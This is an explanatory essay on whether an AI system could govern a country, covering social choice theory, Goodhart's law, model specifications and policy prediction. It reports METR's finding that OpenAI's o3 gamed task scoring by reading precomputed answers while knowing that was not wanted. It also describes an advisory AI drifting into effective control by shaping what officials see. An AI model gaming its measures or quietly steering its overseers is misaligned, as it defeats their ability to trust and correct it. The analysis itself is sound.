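# Whether engineering limits make an AI government infeasible

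## What would it mean for an AI system to govern a country?

In an AI government, an artificial intelligence system would make the decisions that run a state, in place of a person or an assembly. A governing system is an AI system whose decisions on laws, budgets, appointments or crises take effect without a human approving each one. An AI system that drew up the national budget would qualify if the treasury then paid out the money without anyone's further approval, but a chatbot that a minister consults would not.

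The idea is older than present-day AI. In 1962 the Soviet scientist Alexander Kharkevich proposed a computer network for controlling the economy, and between 1971 and 1973 Salvador Allende's government in Chile worked on Project Cybersyn, a computer system to help officials manage the economy. More recently, enthusiasts have proposed chatbots for political office in New Zealand, Russia, Denmark and Britain. Few of these candidacies got far. According to AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, the YouTuber who promoted the Russian chatbot in 2017 apparently never tried to submit its candidacy. However, about a quarter of Europeans surveyed by Spain's IE University in 2019 favoured some measure of government by algorithm.

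Some people do want an AI system to govern a country. *Could a robot be president?* (Kirkpatrick, 2017) relays a Politico article about a small group of scientists and thinkers who would put a computer in charge of the United States once the technology is good enough. An opinion article in The Jerusalem Post predicts that an AI leader will end lobbying, favouritism and nepotism. *Θα μπορούσε ένα σύστημα Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης να είναι Πρόεδρος Δημοκρατίας;*, a column in the Greek newspaper Eleftheria Online, reports second-hand that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has raised the idea too: a robot president would take no bribes, would have no personal ambitions and could measure public opinion all the time. The neuroscientist David Eagleman asks his podcast audience much the same question in *Will It Someday Make Sense to Elect an AI President?* (2026).

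Others favor or expect a smaller role for AI. TechRadar's *AI for President?*, by the founder of the software firm Typemock, gives 2032 as a possible date in its headline, but it proposes an adviser that flags inconsistent laws and predicts the effects of policies for human leaders to vote on. In *Will A.I. Be a Creator or a Destroyer of Worlds?*, Bruce Schneier, a security specialist at Harvard, expects human politicians to rely heavily on AI but does not expect it to replace them. The historian Jill Lepore rejects the whole idea. Landymore (2026), in *Harvard Professor Warns That AI Execs Are Pushing World Toward Factory Farming*, reports her warning of an "artificial state", in which machines owned by corporations make decisions without anyone's consent. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) similarly states as a principle that decisions on fundamental rights, coercion or irreversible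 consequences cannot legitimately be given to an algorithm, "regardless of technical capability".

Most of this argument concerns motives and consent. It leaves open whether an AI government would work, since an AI president that takes no bribes might still wreck the currency.

### What governing asks of a decision-maker

Governing consists of several kinds of decision, and they make quite different demands.

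| Decision | Goal | Information | Time until results appear | Undoing an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budgets and taxes | Growth, fairness and solvency, all competing for the same money | Plentiful statistics, but late and subject to revision | Months for revenue, years for growth and investment | The next budget can change a rate; the debt stays |
| Legislation | General rules for cases nobody has met yet | Existing law, and guesses about who will comply, evade or sue | Years; decades for schools and pensions | Repeal is possible, but people have arranged their lives around the law |
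| Appointments | Good judgement over a whole term of office | Patchy, and partly in the candidates' own hands | Months to years | Easy for a minister, very hard for a judge with life tenure |
| Regulation | A narrower aim, such as safe drugs, against its cost | Technical data, much of it from the firms under regulation | Months to decades | An agency can amend the rule but not the injuries |
| Diplomacy | Security and advantage, with priorities that states hide | Partial, and sometimes false on purpose | Days to decades | Lost trust takes years to rebuild; nobody can undo a war |
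| Emergencies | Fewer deaths and less damage, weighed against liberties | Scarce and contradictory in the first hours | Hours to weeks | Often impossible |

The time column matters because learning depends on feedback. A chess program can play millions of games against itself, and each one ends in a clear win, loss or draw. A government on a four-year term passes about four budgets, and some of their effects arrive after it has left office. Central bankers commonly expect a change in interest rates to take a year or two to have its main effect on inflation. By then, an oil shock or an election abroad may also have moved inflation, and the bank cannot observe what would have happened if it had left rates alone. A national economy has randomness, delays, network effects and extreme events, and *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) argues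 that machine learning struggles to model, predict and control systems with these features.

Learning by trial and error is safer when mistakes can be reversed. If an agency wrongly refuses a routine business licence, a successful appeal limits the loss to a few weeks' trade. A wrong order in a military stand-off may leave no chance to correct it. A machine's speed is also most attractive in emergencies, since a bank run or a missile warning can leave only minutes to respond. The pressure to delegate decisions to AI could therefore be greatest when information is worst and errors are hardest to reverse.

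### Degrees of delegation

Delegation means handing a defined set of decisions to a machine, and it comes in degrees. *The AI president* (Al Lily, 2024) classifies AI leaders by their level of responsibility, the voting system and how binding their decisions are. The four resulting types are the AI Consultant, the AI Minister, the AI President and the AI Dictator. Judging by the names and criteria, a consultant gives non-binding advice, a minister holds one portfolio, and a president and a dictator both hold the whole executive, presumably differing in whether anybody votes.

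For an engineer, what matters most is how binding the system's decisions are and who is responsible for them, because these determine what happens when the system is wrong. This section distinguishes four degrees of AI government.

At the lowest level of AI involvement, the system is an adviser. A president asks it a question, reads the answer and decides. Even this role has an engineering problem. *Can a president consult an AI oracle?* (Bryson, 2026) points out that a chatbot's answer may not have come from the sources it names. Checking the answer against those sources takes staff and time.

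The next form is supervised automation, where the system acts and officials oversee it. *The Algorithmic State Architecture (ASA)* (2025) defines algorithmic government similarly, as the use of algorithms and artificial agents to augment or automate public decisions "while maintaining human oversight".

At the third degree, the system makes binding decisions in one field without an official reviewing each case. Researchers have studied algorithms in several such fields, though often as aids to human decision-makers. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) lists work on bail, child protection hearings, tenancy and credit. It reports that algorithms may improve on biased or inattentive judges in bail decisions, but that researchers have also found algorithms replicating bias, invading privacy and entrenching inequality.

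At the highest degree, an AI system is the sole executive and makes every decision in the table at once. This is harder than handling all the fields separately, because decisions in one field affect others, as when a tariff affects diplomacy or an emergency strains the budget. There are also no human ministers in neighbouring fields who might notice a mistake.

Some proposals don't fit neatly on this scale. In *Against Against Handover*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who finds rule by well-designed AI plausible, sets out five proposals from weakest to strongest. In the first, AI soldiers are loyal to democracy itself, not to any commander, so no president can use them for a coup. They would not make policy, but they would have final control over force, and nobody could overrule them if they misjudged what democracy required. The second is an AI that runs for president and wins. The third gives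 each citizen a personal AI that negotiates and votes as the citizen would with more time and knowledge, and the citizen can override it.

The official degree of delegation can also differ from the real one. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) describes how a system that only assists can end up in effective control while the ruler still signs the decisions, because it shapes what officials report, which context reaches the ruler and what the first draft contains. A minister who gets four hundred recommendations a day and has ten seconds for each has in practice delegated the decisions, even if the system is officially only an adviser. Bryson sees no simple way to monitor for this and trusts the network of people who hold a leader to account. A rough test would be whether the official has the time and independent information to reject a recommendation, and whether they ever do.

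### How an AI model becomes an agent

The AI systems that people now propose for such roles are mostly built on large language models. A model of this kind is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers do not set these by hand. A training program feeds the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every next fragment of a word). The program then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that really came next:

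penalty = −ln p(actual next word | preceding words)

The penalty is about 0.7 if the model gave the right word a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gave it a probability of 0.01. The program calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the penalty, then adjusts them all slightly to lower it. After training on trillions of words, the model has learned grammar, many facts, and habits of reasoning that help with prediction.

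The resulting model continues text but does not yet follow instructions reliably, so developers train it further, first on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a scoring process rates the attempts, and training makes attempts like the highly rated ones more likely. The ratings may come from people, from a second model that imitates their ratings, or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests.

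An AI agent is an AI model that takes a series of actions through tools in pursuit of a goal. An ordinary program gives the model the goal and a list of tools, such as a database search or a payment order. The model outputs a request to use one of them. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again, until the task ends or somebody stops it. If the tools can release funds and publish regulations, the same loop becomes a governing system.

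A conventional benefits calculator has a line of code that cuts the payment when income passes a threshold, and a lawyer can check that line against the statute. A language model has no such line about unemployment or borders. Its dispositions are spread over billions of numbers, and developers mostly change them by training the model again and looking at the results. They can write rules into the model's instructions, but whether it follows them also depends on what it has learned. Al Lily considers AI's main drawback to be that a system will always be limited by its programmer's capabilities and intentions. That describes the benefits calculator better than a trained model, because developers choose the model's data, scoring and tools, but its behaviour can still depart from everybody's intentions even when no line of code is faulty.

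### The infeasibility argument

The argument that this cannot produce a government runs as follows.

1. To govern a country reliably, an AI system needs a specification (a statement of what it should achieve and must not do, precise enough to build and check against), robustness (continued acceptable behaviour in unfamiliar conditions and under deliberate manipulation) and verification (proof, tests or inspections that establish that it meets the specification).
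2. Present engineering cannot supply these for the decisions of a national government.
3. Engineering will not supply them in the near term, meaning up to about 2031.
4. So no AI system will be able to govern a country reliably in the near term.

Pournaras and colleagues supply much of the material for the second premise, though their own aim is to find good uses for AI in democracy. On specification, they write that there is "no established science telling us what goal function to optimize for", and they note doubts about whether anyone should try to optimise a society at all. They also list poor transferability, which matters for robustness because a model fitted to one setting fails in another, and black-box algorithms, which matter for verification because their actions are hard to explain.

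The lack of any one of the three requirements is enough for the argument's conclusion, so opponents must answer all three premises. But each premise has a weak point. Human rulers have never met the first requirement, since no country checks its prime minister against a specification. A defender of the premise can answer that people have long experience of how human leaders go wrong, and that a human leader needs thousands of others to carry out an order, some of whom may refuse. The second premise may hold for a sole executive but fail for a licensing office, so nobody can assess it without knowing how much authority is delegated. The third is a forecast, and the faster AI systems are improving, the less evidence about today's systems supports it.

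In his essay, Alexander proposes a "perfectly-aligned" future version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, as president, and asks readers to vote on the assumption that it is perfectly aligned. He answers those who doubt that this could ever be true by saying that a machine can already cut a straighter edge than any human hand. That is true, but the maker of that machine knows what ninety degrees is and can measure it. Those who argue that AI government is infeasible say that we neither know what good government is nor have a way to measure it.

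"Infeasible" can mean three things here, and the evidence for one does not carry over to the others.

"Infeasible" may mean impossible in principle. Pournaras and colleagues list fundamental limits that include Gödel's undecidability, Turing's halting problem and deterministic chaos. Gödel proved that if a set of axioms is consistent, rich enough for arithmetic and listable by a computer, some statements can be neither proved nor refuted from it. Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the run will ever end. In a chaotic system, small measurement errors grow until long-range forecasts are worthless. These limits are real, but they make a weak case against machine government in particular. A human cabinet cannot forecast chaos either, and although Turing's result rules out a universal checker, engineers can still prove things about one particular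 program. The computer scientists Frédéric Berdoz and Roger Wattenhofer have even proved that, under certain assumptions, an approximately aligned governing policy exists.

It may mean not buildable with known methods. This is a claim about the state of the art, and new methods can overturn it.

"Infeasible" may also mean that an AI government could be built, but nobody could show beforehand that it was fit to govern, even though it might govern well. A more capable model would not automatically remove this obstacle, because the results of a pension reform, for example, would take just as long to arrive. Showing fitness beforehand would require evidence that does not depend on waiting for such results.

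None of the three prevents a government from installing such a system. In September 2025, Albania gave an AI system, Diella, the title of minister, with what Nesta, the British innovation foundation, calls "symbolic executive power". Nesta also describes an AI company that has bought an island in the Philippines, where it intends to found the first AI-governed nation. A decree or a purchase is enough to install an AI government, but governing reliably requires making acceptable decisions year after year, including when something unprecedented happens. A country could therefore have an AI government by 2031 even if the infeasibility argument is entirely correct.

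## Can a government's goals be written down for a machine?

An optimising machine predicts the outcome of each action open to it, scores the predicted outcomes and takes the action with the highest score. To choose between a hospital programme and a tax cut, a governing system must rank one outcome above the other or treat them as equal. If it has hundreds of options, those comparisons must form a consistent ranking. In a tax optimiser, programmers write the formula that produces the ranking. An agent built on a language model may contain no such formula, but anyone checking its decisions still needs a standard to check them against.

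Pournaras and colleagues wrote that no science establishes what that standard should be for a society. Citizens rank the outcomes differently, and whatever a computer can measure is only a proxy for what they care about. Even a country in full agreement could therefore give its machine the wrong target.

### Why rankings do not add up

Suppose a country has a windfall to spend and three equally large blocs of voters, who rank the options like this:

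- Bloc 1: hospitals, then a tax cut, then paying off debt
- Bloc 2: a tax cut, then paying off debt, then hospitals
- Bloc 3: paying off debt, then hospitals, then a tax cut

Blocs 1 and 3 prefer hospitals to the tax cut, and blocs 1 and 2 prefer the tax cut to paying off debt. A consistent majority ranking would therefore put hospitals above paying off debt, but blocs 2 and 3 prefer paying off debt to hospitals. The majority preferences form a cycle, so they can't be turned into a ranking, even though each bloc's own ranking is sensible. The Marquis de Condorcet published this paradox in 1785.

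A machine told to do what most people prefer has no best option here. If it compares hospitals with the tax cut and then compares the winner with paying off debt, it pays off debt. If it starts by comparing the tax cut with paying off debt, it builds hospitals. Whoever sets the order of comparison therefore decides the policy. A system that reconsidered every year could also keep changing policy indefinitely, even if no citizen changed their mind.

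The economist Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 whether some cleverer rule would do better. He set out conditions for any rule that turns individual rankings into a social one, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives them in their now standard form:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule must work for every possible combination of individual rankings. Three people and three options already make 2,197 combinations, counting ties.
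- Social ordering: the result must always be a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, the social ranking must put x above y.
- Non-dictatorship: there must be no person whose strict preferences always become society's, whatever everyone else wants.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the social ranking of x and y must depend only on how people rank x against y, and not on where they put z.

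Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule meets all five.

Majority voting fails on social ordering, as the windfall shows. The Borda count fails on independence. With four options, each voter gives four points to their favourite, three to the next and so on. If one voter ranks the options A, B, C, D and two voters rank them B, A, C, D, B wins by 11 points to 10. If the first voter pretends to like B least, B drops to 9 and A wins, although nobody has changed their view of A against B. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that when at least three options can win, every rule for picking a single winner, except dictatorship, sometimes rewards a voter for lying. If a governing system combined the preferences of millions of people using a formula they could look up, its designers would have to expect some of them to lie.

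More computing power won't help, since Arrow's theorem is a proof about all possible rules. But the theorem applies equally to parliaments, and it doesn't show that every society has cycles. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting among an odd number of voters always gives a ranking if the options lie along one line, such as more or less spending on the army, and each person likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite. The median voter's favourite then ranks first. That could work for a single item of spending, but a whole budget has hundreds of items, and there is rarely one line along which everybody arranges them.

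Another way to avoid Arrow's result is to ask people for grades instead of rankings. If they mark each policy as good, acceptable or terrible, ranking policies by their median grade meets all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades. But everyone must mean roughly the same thing by each grade. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when people's thresholds differ too much, the grades carry no more information than rankings, and a result very similar to Arrow's applies.

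### Adding up well-being

For machines, the most important way around Arrow's impossibility result is to give the rule numbers for how well off each person would be. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, call richer information of this kind the most promising way out. The numbers must be cardinal, meaning that the sizes of the gaps between them carry information. They must also be comparable between people, because Amartya Sen proved that the impossibility still holds with cardinal numbers alone.

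Adding up people's utilities is meaningful only if something fixes how one person's unit compares with another's. Suppose policy X gives Ann a utility of 3 and Bob 4, while policy Y gives Ann 5 and Bob 3. Y has the higher total, by 8 to 7. Multiplying all of Bob's numbers by ten changes neither his preferences nor their relative strengths, but X then has the higher total, by 43 to 35. Arrow thought that nothing could fix how the units compare, and that adding one person's utility to another's made no sense.

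Governments already add up changes in different people's well-being. British Treasury guidance from 2021 values a one-point rise in one person's life satisfaction for one year, on a scale from 0 to 10, at about £13,000. This treats one person's rise from 3 to 4 as worth the same as another's rise from 7 to 8. The assumption is useful and perhaps roughly right, but no measurement can confirm it, and an AI government would apply it to every decision.

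Even with comparable numbers, somebody has to choose how to combine them. A social welfare function is a rule that turns the well-being of all individuals into one score for society. (Arrow used the term more broadly, for any rule that turns individual rankings into a social one.) One family of such functions is the power means. For n people with well-being u₁ to uₙ, all above zero, the score is

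W = ((u₁ᵖ + u₂ᵖ + … + uₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

where p is a number that the designer picks, usually 1 or less. At p = 1 the formula is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean (multiply the n numbers and take the nth root), and as p falls towards minus infinity it becomes the minimum, so that only the worst-off person counts. The lower p is, the more a loss to someone badly off weighs against a gain to someone comfortable.

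Take three groups of equal size. Policy A leaves them at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. Policy B leaves each at 0.6.

| Formula | p | Policy A | Policy B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 0.67 | 0.60 | A |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0.55 | 0.60 | B |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 0.42 | 0.60 | B |
| Minimum | −∞ | 0.20 | 0.60 | B |

The ranking of the two policies reverses at a p of about 0.41. Data cannot settle which p to use, and two economists who agree on every fact about both policies can still disagree about it. Choosing p means deciding how much the third group may lose so that the first two can gain, a question that parties contest in elections. An engineer who sets p = 1 because it is the default has made a political decision, probably without noticing.

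The formulas also require different data. The average requires gains and losses to be comparable across people, the minimum requires levels of welfare to be comparable so that the worst-off person can be identified, and the geometric mean requires a meaningful zero. The discount rate must also be chosen. A benefit of 100 in fifty years' time counts as 18 today at a rate of 3.5% a year and as 47 at 1.5%, a difference large enough to decide whether to build a sea wall. Berdoz and Wattenhofer's formal guarantee takes a social welfare function as given, so all of these choices have to be made before it can be applied.

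### Goodhart's law

Even if a country agreed on a formula for its goals, the machine would still depend on data it can read, such as waiting times, incomes and survey answers. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once it becomes a target. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who pointed out in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once a central bank uses them to control the economy.

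In the early 2000s, English ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. In 2006, Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood reported that some services had recorded many response times just under eight minutes and far fewer just over, a pattern that traffic does not produce. Inspectors had found that about a third of the services had "corrected" some of their times. Part of the reported improvement was probably real, but nobody could tell from the figures how much.

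Some of the damage occurs even when the system does not cheat. Suppose a policy's measured score is its true value plus an independent error, and both follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. The policy with the best score out of many will usually be a good one with a lucky error, and on average half of its apparent advantage is luck. The best of ten policies scores about 2.2 but has a true value of about 1.1, while the best of a thousand scores about 4.6 but has a true value of about 2.3. The more policies a system searches, the more the best score overstates the true value, although in this mild case the true value also keeps rising.

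A system that can act on the measurement itself can raise its score without getting closer to the goal. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model had exploited the scoring in about 30% of its runs on a set of AI research tasks. In one run, o3 was asked to speed up a program. It instead searched the computer's memory for the answer that the scoring code had already worked out, and returned that. On METR's larger collection of tasks, where the model mostly could not see the scoring code, the rate was below 1%. METR also asked o3 ten times whether what it had done was what the user wanted, and it answered no every time. The model had learned to raise the score even though it understood the intention, so describing the intention well was no protection. A governing system scored partly on the unemployment rate might be able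 to improve its score in a similar way, because it would have some power over who counts as unemployed.

### A tax system that optimises itself

Mökander and Schroeder (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector*, examine what a full specification would involve in one field. They imagine a country that has agreed to reduce economic inequality and hands its tax code to a reinforcement learning system. The system tries different taxes on different people, observes how they respond, revises the policy and repeats the process indefinitely. Earlier work on the AI Economist did something similar, but only in simulation, while in this scenario each revision becomes law.

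Policymakers have to settle three things before they switch the system on. They need a goal function, perhaps the Gini index together with a matching measure for wealth. The Gini index runs from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 1, when one person has all of it. Policymakers also choose the levers: what to tax, at what rates, and with which exemptions and credits. Finally, they decide which data the system may use. It needs more than national averages because it has to learn how particular people and groups change their behaviour.

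Reducing income inequality is hard to specify as a goal function. Three people with incomes of 20, 30 and 40 have a Gini index of about 0.15, while three people with 10 each have an index of 0. A system that minimises the index would score the second group as better, although everyone in it is poorer. Mökander and Schroeder suggest adding a constraint, such as protecting the worst-off. But they also note that reinforcement learning puts no value on anything outside the goal function and its constraints, and a tax system should avoid damaging many things, including savings, marriages, small firms and people's willingness to declare their income. They advise giving the system few policy levers, which limits both the harm and the good it can do.

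Even if the list were complete, another problem would remain. A system that learns how citizens respond to taxes also learns how to shape what they want, so it could improve its results by changing their preferences instead of its policy. In the thought experiment, the system is supposed to shape attitudes to fit the tax code. But this is a flaw in a specification that relies on citizens' preferences to judge the system, because the system can change those preferences.

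Mökander and Schroeder conclude that such a tax system is conceivable, but admit that even Sweden lacks the linked financial data it would need. They also see a benefit in writing a government's goal into a machine, because the government would have to state the goal publicly, where people can argue with it. But they arrived at their goal by assuming a political consensus that they call highly unlikely.

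Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, argues that the whole difficulty lies in assuming that a government's goals can be written down for a machine. He compares three tasks. When the task is to predict when a machine part will fail, hardly anyone disputes the goal or the means. When it is to improve how pupils learn, people share the goal but disagree about the means, such as tracking children's behaviour. When it is to make "better" political decisions, they don't share the goal either, so there is nothing to optimise until people have settled what "better" means through a political process. Rehak therefore considers it circular to expect AI to supply a solution above politics, because the system needs as an input the agreement it is supposed to produce.

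Rehak is right about machines that claim to find the neutral answer, and his argument also counts against a system that sets its own goals and against calling p = 1 objective. But some improvements need no negotiation over values, since a change that leaves everybody better off is better on any of the formulas above. Rehak also gives no reason why a machine could not pursue a goal that a parliament has negotiated.

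### Learning the goals from people

One reply is that nobody has to write the goals down, because a machine can learn them from people's choices. In the usual method, people see two answers and pick the better one. A second model then learns to give each answer a score s so that

probability that people prefer a to b = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(a) − s(b)))

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers either one is 50%, and if one scores a point higher, its chance rises to 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions match the recorded choices, and the scores then serve as the ratings in reinforcement learning. The method is appealing because people can recognise a good answer before they can define one, just as a teacher can mark an essay without a formula.

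Learning from raters' choices does not get around Arrow's theorem. When raters disagree and the model cannot tell them apart, it has to merge their choices into a single score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in 2023 that the standard procedure in effect merges them by the Borda count, a voting rule the developers did not mean to choose. Like the Borda count, the procedure is vulnerable to raters who answer strategically.

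Learning a goal from human ratings doesn't avoid Goodhart's law either, because the learned score is also a proxy. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained models against a learned imitation of a fixed "gold" scorer. As training went on, the imitation's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. A more basic obstacle for government is that raters can judge an answer on a screen, but they would have to live through a pension reform to judge it. Their preference today is a guess about how the reform would turn out.

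### Written constitutions for models

AI companies have gone back to writing part of the specification in words. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec and Anthropic publishes a constitution, and both train their models on these documents. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out a choice between giving a model clear rules and decision procedures and cultivating good values that it applies with judgement. Anthropic mostly does the second but keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions. Rules are easier to check than judgement, but they fail in cases nobody foresaw, which judgement handles better. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) criticises Anthropic on the grounds that if the model decides how to balance competing principles, the document does not specify what it will do when they conflict.

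Conflicts between written principles are common. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that set one value against another and gave them to twelve models from four companies. One request concerned whether an internet company should charge poor rural areas less than rich urban ones, a question familiar to utilities regulators. Claude Opus 4 argued for equity, while GPT-4.1 stressed profit. The models diverged sharply in over 70,000 cases, with some favouring a value that others opposed. In the cases with the most disagreement, all five OpenAI models tested broke OpenAI's specification on the same request 5 to 13 times as often as in other cases. Often no answer could satisfy every principle, for instance when "assume best intentions" conflicted with a safety rule.

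The three AI models that Zhang and colleagues used as judges also disagreed about what counted as a breach, with agreement of 0.42 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The requests were artificial and designed to provoke conflict, so the rates are a poor guide to everyday use. But government consists largely of such conflicts, because easy questions seldom reach a minister.

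Published measurements of how closely models follow clear principles began to appear in 2025. *SpecEval* (2025) found a gap of nearly 20% between companies in how consistently their models met their own guidelines. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, report OpenAI's own figures on 596 prompts that cover every text-related part of the Model Spec. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, o3 80%, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Compliance has improved but seems to have levelled off in the high 80s. The prompts were simple, none tried to trick the model, and another OpenAI model graded the answers. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute numbers too seriously, because a lapse in tone counts as heavily as a dangerous answer.

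*BMMS* (Rhodes and Singer, 2026) tested only the rules that a document marks as binding, and included prompts that push the model to break them. GPT-4o violated OpenAI's binding rules in 58 of 160 tests. Claude Haiku violated Anthropic's in 0 of 88, and Claude Sonnet in 3 of 87. Part of that contrast arises because Anthropic's document is easier to obey. On OpenAI's rules, the two Claude models failed about 19% of the time. On a smaller matched set, GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, still broke 31.7% of OpenAI's binding rules, compared with 41.5% for GPT-4o. These rates depend heavily on who marks the answers. On a re-marked sample, GPT-4o's violation rate ranged from 22.5% to 42.5% across judges, though the order of the models hardly changed. The method also tends to strip the qualifications from a rule before testing it, which makes violations look more frequent than they are.

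Rhodes and Singer also extracted 1,003 obligations from eleven documents and assessed which ones an AI system could keep or break in a single response. The share was 68% for AI companies' specifications. It was 25% for financial conduct regulation, mostly because such rules bind a firm and its procedures rather than a particular statement or act. A government therefore could not simply use its statutes as a machine's specification. Somebody would first have to translate duties on institutions into duties on the system, and each translation could accidentally change the law.

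None of this amounts to reliable obedience. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan reasonably asks developers to report how closely their models follow their specifications, but there are no comparable figures for humans.

### AI-assisted deliberation

If a government's goals have to come from politics, AI might help with that process. Opinion polls record quick answers to fixed questions, but on the platform Polis, participants write their own statements and vote on each other's, and the software looks for statements that win support from people who otherwise disagree. Language models go further by reading thousands of free-form opinions and drafting a position that a group might share.

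Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the best-known trial in 2024. Their system drafted several group statements, predicted how each participant would rank them, combined the predicted rankings using a voting rule called the Schulze method, and showed the group the winner. More than 5,000 people in Britain took part. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. Arrow's theorem applies to the Schulze method, which gives up independence of irrelevant alternatives.

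Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, doubt that there is a single collective will for deliberation software to find. A people holds many conflicting views, and the will it appears to have depends partly on how it is asked. They would therefore use the software's summaries to show citizens where they agree and what divides them, and they warn against making the summaries binding. If they are right, better software can improve the input to a specification of a government's goals but cannot complete the specification.

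In practice, the public's decisions about AI systems are still far from binding. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) describes six levels of public control over an AI system, from none, through advice and then rules that the owner may veto, up to a public process that also decides when and how the public decides. It discusses an experiment in which Anthropic asked a roughly representative group of Americans to propose and vote on principles for a model. Anthropic trained a research model on the results and later used one of the clauses in training a model that it released. The public's role was advisory, because Anthropic decided what to keep.

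### Governing without a complete specification

Human governments have no complete specification of their goals either. The United States Constitution mentions the general welfare but does not define it. Legislators often pass vague phrases because they can agree on the words but not on what they mean, and they leave the courts to settle the meaning case by case. If people can govern with goals this vague, it seems unfair to demand a full ranking of outcomes from a machine.

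Judges already work from vague laws, so the infeasibility argument asks too much if it demands an answer to every conceivable trade-off in advance. But this doesn't show that any agent can work from a vague text. A judge interpreting "reasonable force" draws on a life among the people who wrote the phrase, gives reasons that a higher court can reject, and decides one case at a time. A model relies on its training, perhaps in a million cases on the same afternoon, and different companies' models interpret the same phrase differently. Models learn from an enormous record of human judgement, so their readings are often sensible, but a wrong reading would spread further than a judge's before anyone corrected it.

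Partial specifications also work well when they are narrow. The British government sets the Bank of England a target of 2% inflation, and if inflation strays more than a percentage point from it, the governor has to write an open letter explaining why. Parliament gave the Bank one aim and a few policy tools, and ministers can change the target next year. A machine could work to a remit like that without anyone settling what a good society is. A machine acting as sole executive could not, because it would have to decide how much unemployment to accept for lower inflation, and how much more of either to accept for a larger navy. Somebody would have to set those trade-offs beforehand or leave them to whatever the system picked up in training.

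## Can a machine predict what its policies will do?

Parliament can give a central bank a target of 2% inflation, but the bank still has to work out what a higher interest rate would do to prices. A governing system would have to make the same kind of prediction for every law and budget. It would need a world model, which predicts the state of society that follows from a given action. Even a perfect ranking of outcomes would not help the system choose a policy if it could not predict each policy's outcome.

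### Causes and patterns

Cities with more police officers often have more crime, partly because governments send officers to where crime is high. The number of officers can therefore help predict a city's crime rate, but a government that used the same pattern to choose a policy would cut its police force to reduce crime. Historical records directly give P(crime | many officers), the probability of crime in cities that happen to have many officers. To choose a policy, the government needs P(crime | do(many officers)), the probability of crime if it puts the officers there itself. To estimate that, researchers need either an experiment that assigns officers at random or a convincing account of why some cities had more of them.

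For a single country, the effect of a policy is

effect = outcome with the policy − outcome without it

and only one of the two outcomes ever happens. If a country cuts a tax and employment rises, nobody can look up employment in the same country without the cut. Researchers fill the gap with earlier years or similar countries. But there are only about 200 countries, and those that cut the tax usually differed from the others beforehand.

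Slow results make prediction even harder. Suppose a reform raises economic growth by half a percentage point a year, a large gain, while growth varies from year to year by about two points for other reasons. If the years are independent, a before-and-after comparison would need about 250 years on each side of the reform to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. Detailed data on firms and regions can shorten the wait considerably, but a faster computer can't supply data from years that haven't happened yet.

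### The Lucas critique

People also change their behaviour when policy changes. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas pointed out that what people do depends partly on the policy they expect, so a relationship that held under one policy may fail under another. Suppose that unemployment, in percent, follows

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

because firms hire more when prices rise faster than workers expected when they agreed their wages. Inflation has fluctuated around 2% for decades, and everyone expects 2%. An AI system trained on those decades would find that each extra point of inflation came with half a point less unemployment, and it would predict that 6% inflation would cut unemployment to 3%. At first it might be right. Once workers came to expect 6%, though, they would demand wages to match, and unemployment would return to 5% with inflation still at 6%. The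 prediction would fail even if every number in the training data was accurate, because expected inflation had never moved and the system had no chance to learn that it mattered.

Economists have usually responded by modelling what they think stays the same when policy changes, such as people's preferences and the available technology, and deriving behaviour from that. This helps only if those things do stay the same. In Mökander and Schroeder's thought experiment, a tax system can change what citizens want, so even preferences could not be assumed fixed.

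### Hayek's knowledge problem

Friedrich Hayek made an older objection in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued that no central planner could run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge exists only in scattered pieces. A shipper knows which vessels are sailing half empty this week, and a foreman knows which machine is about to break. Much of this knowledge is out of date before anyone could report it, and some of it is skill that people cannot put into words. Prices let people act on this knowledge without reporting it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers everywhere use less tin without knowing why.

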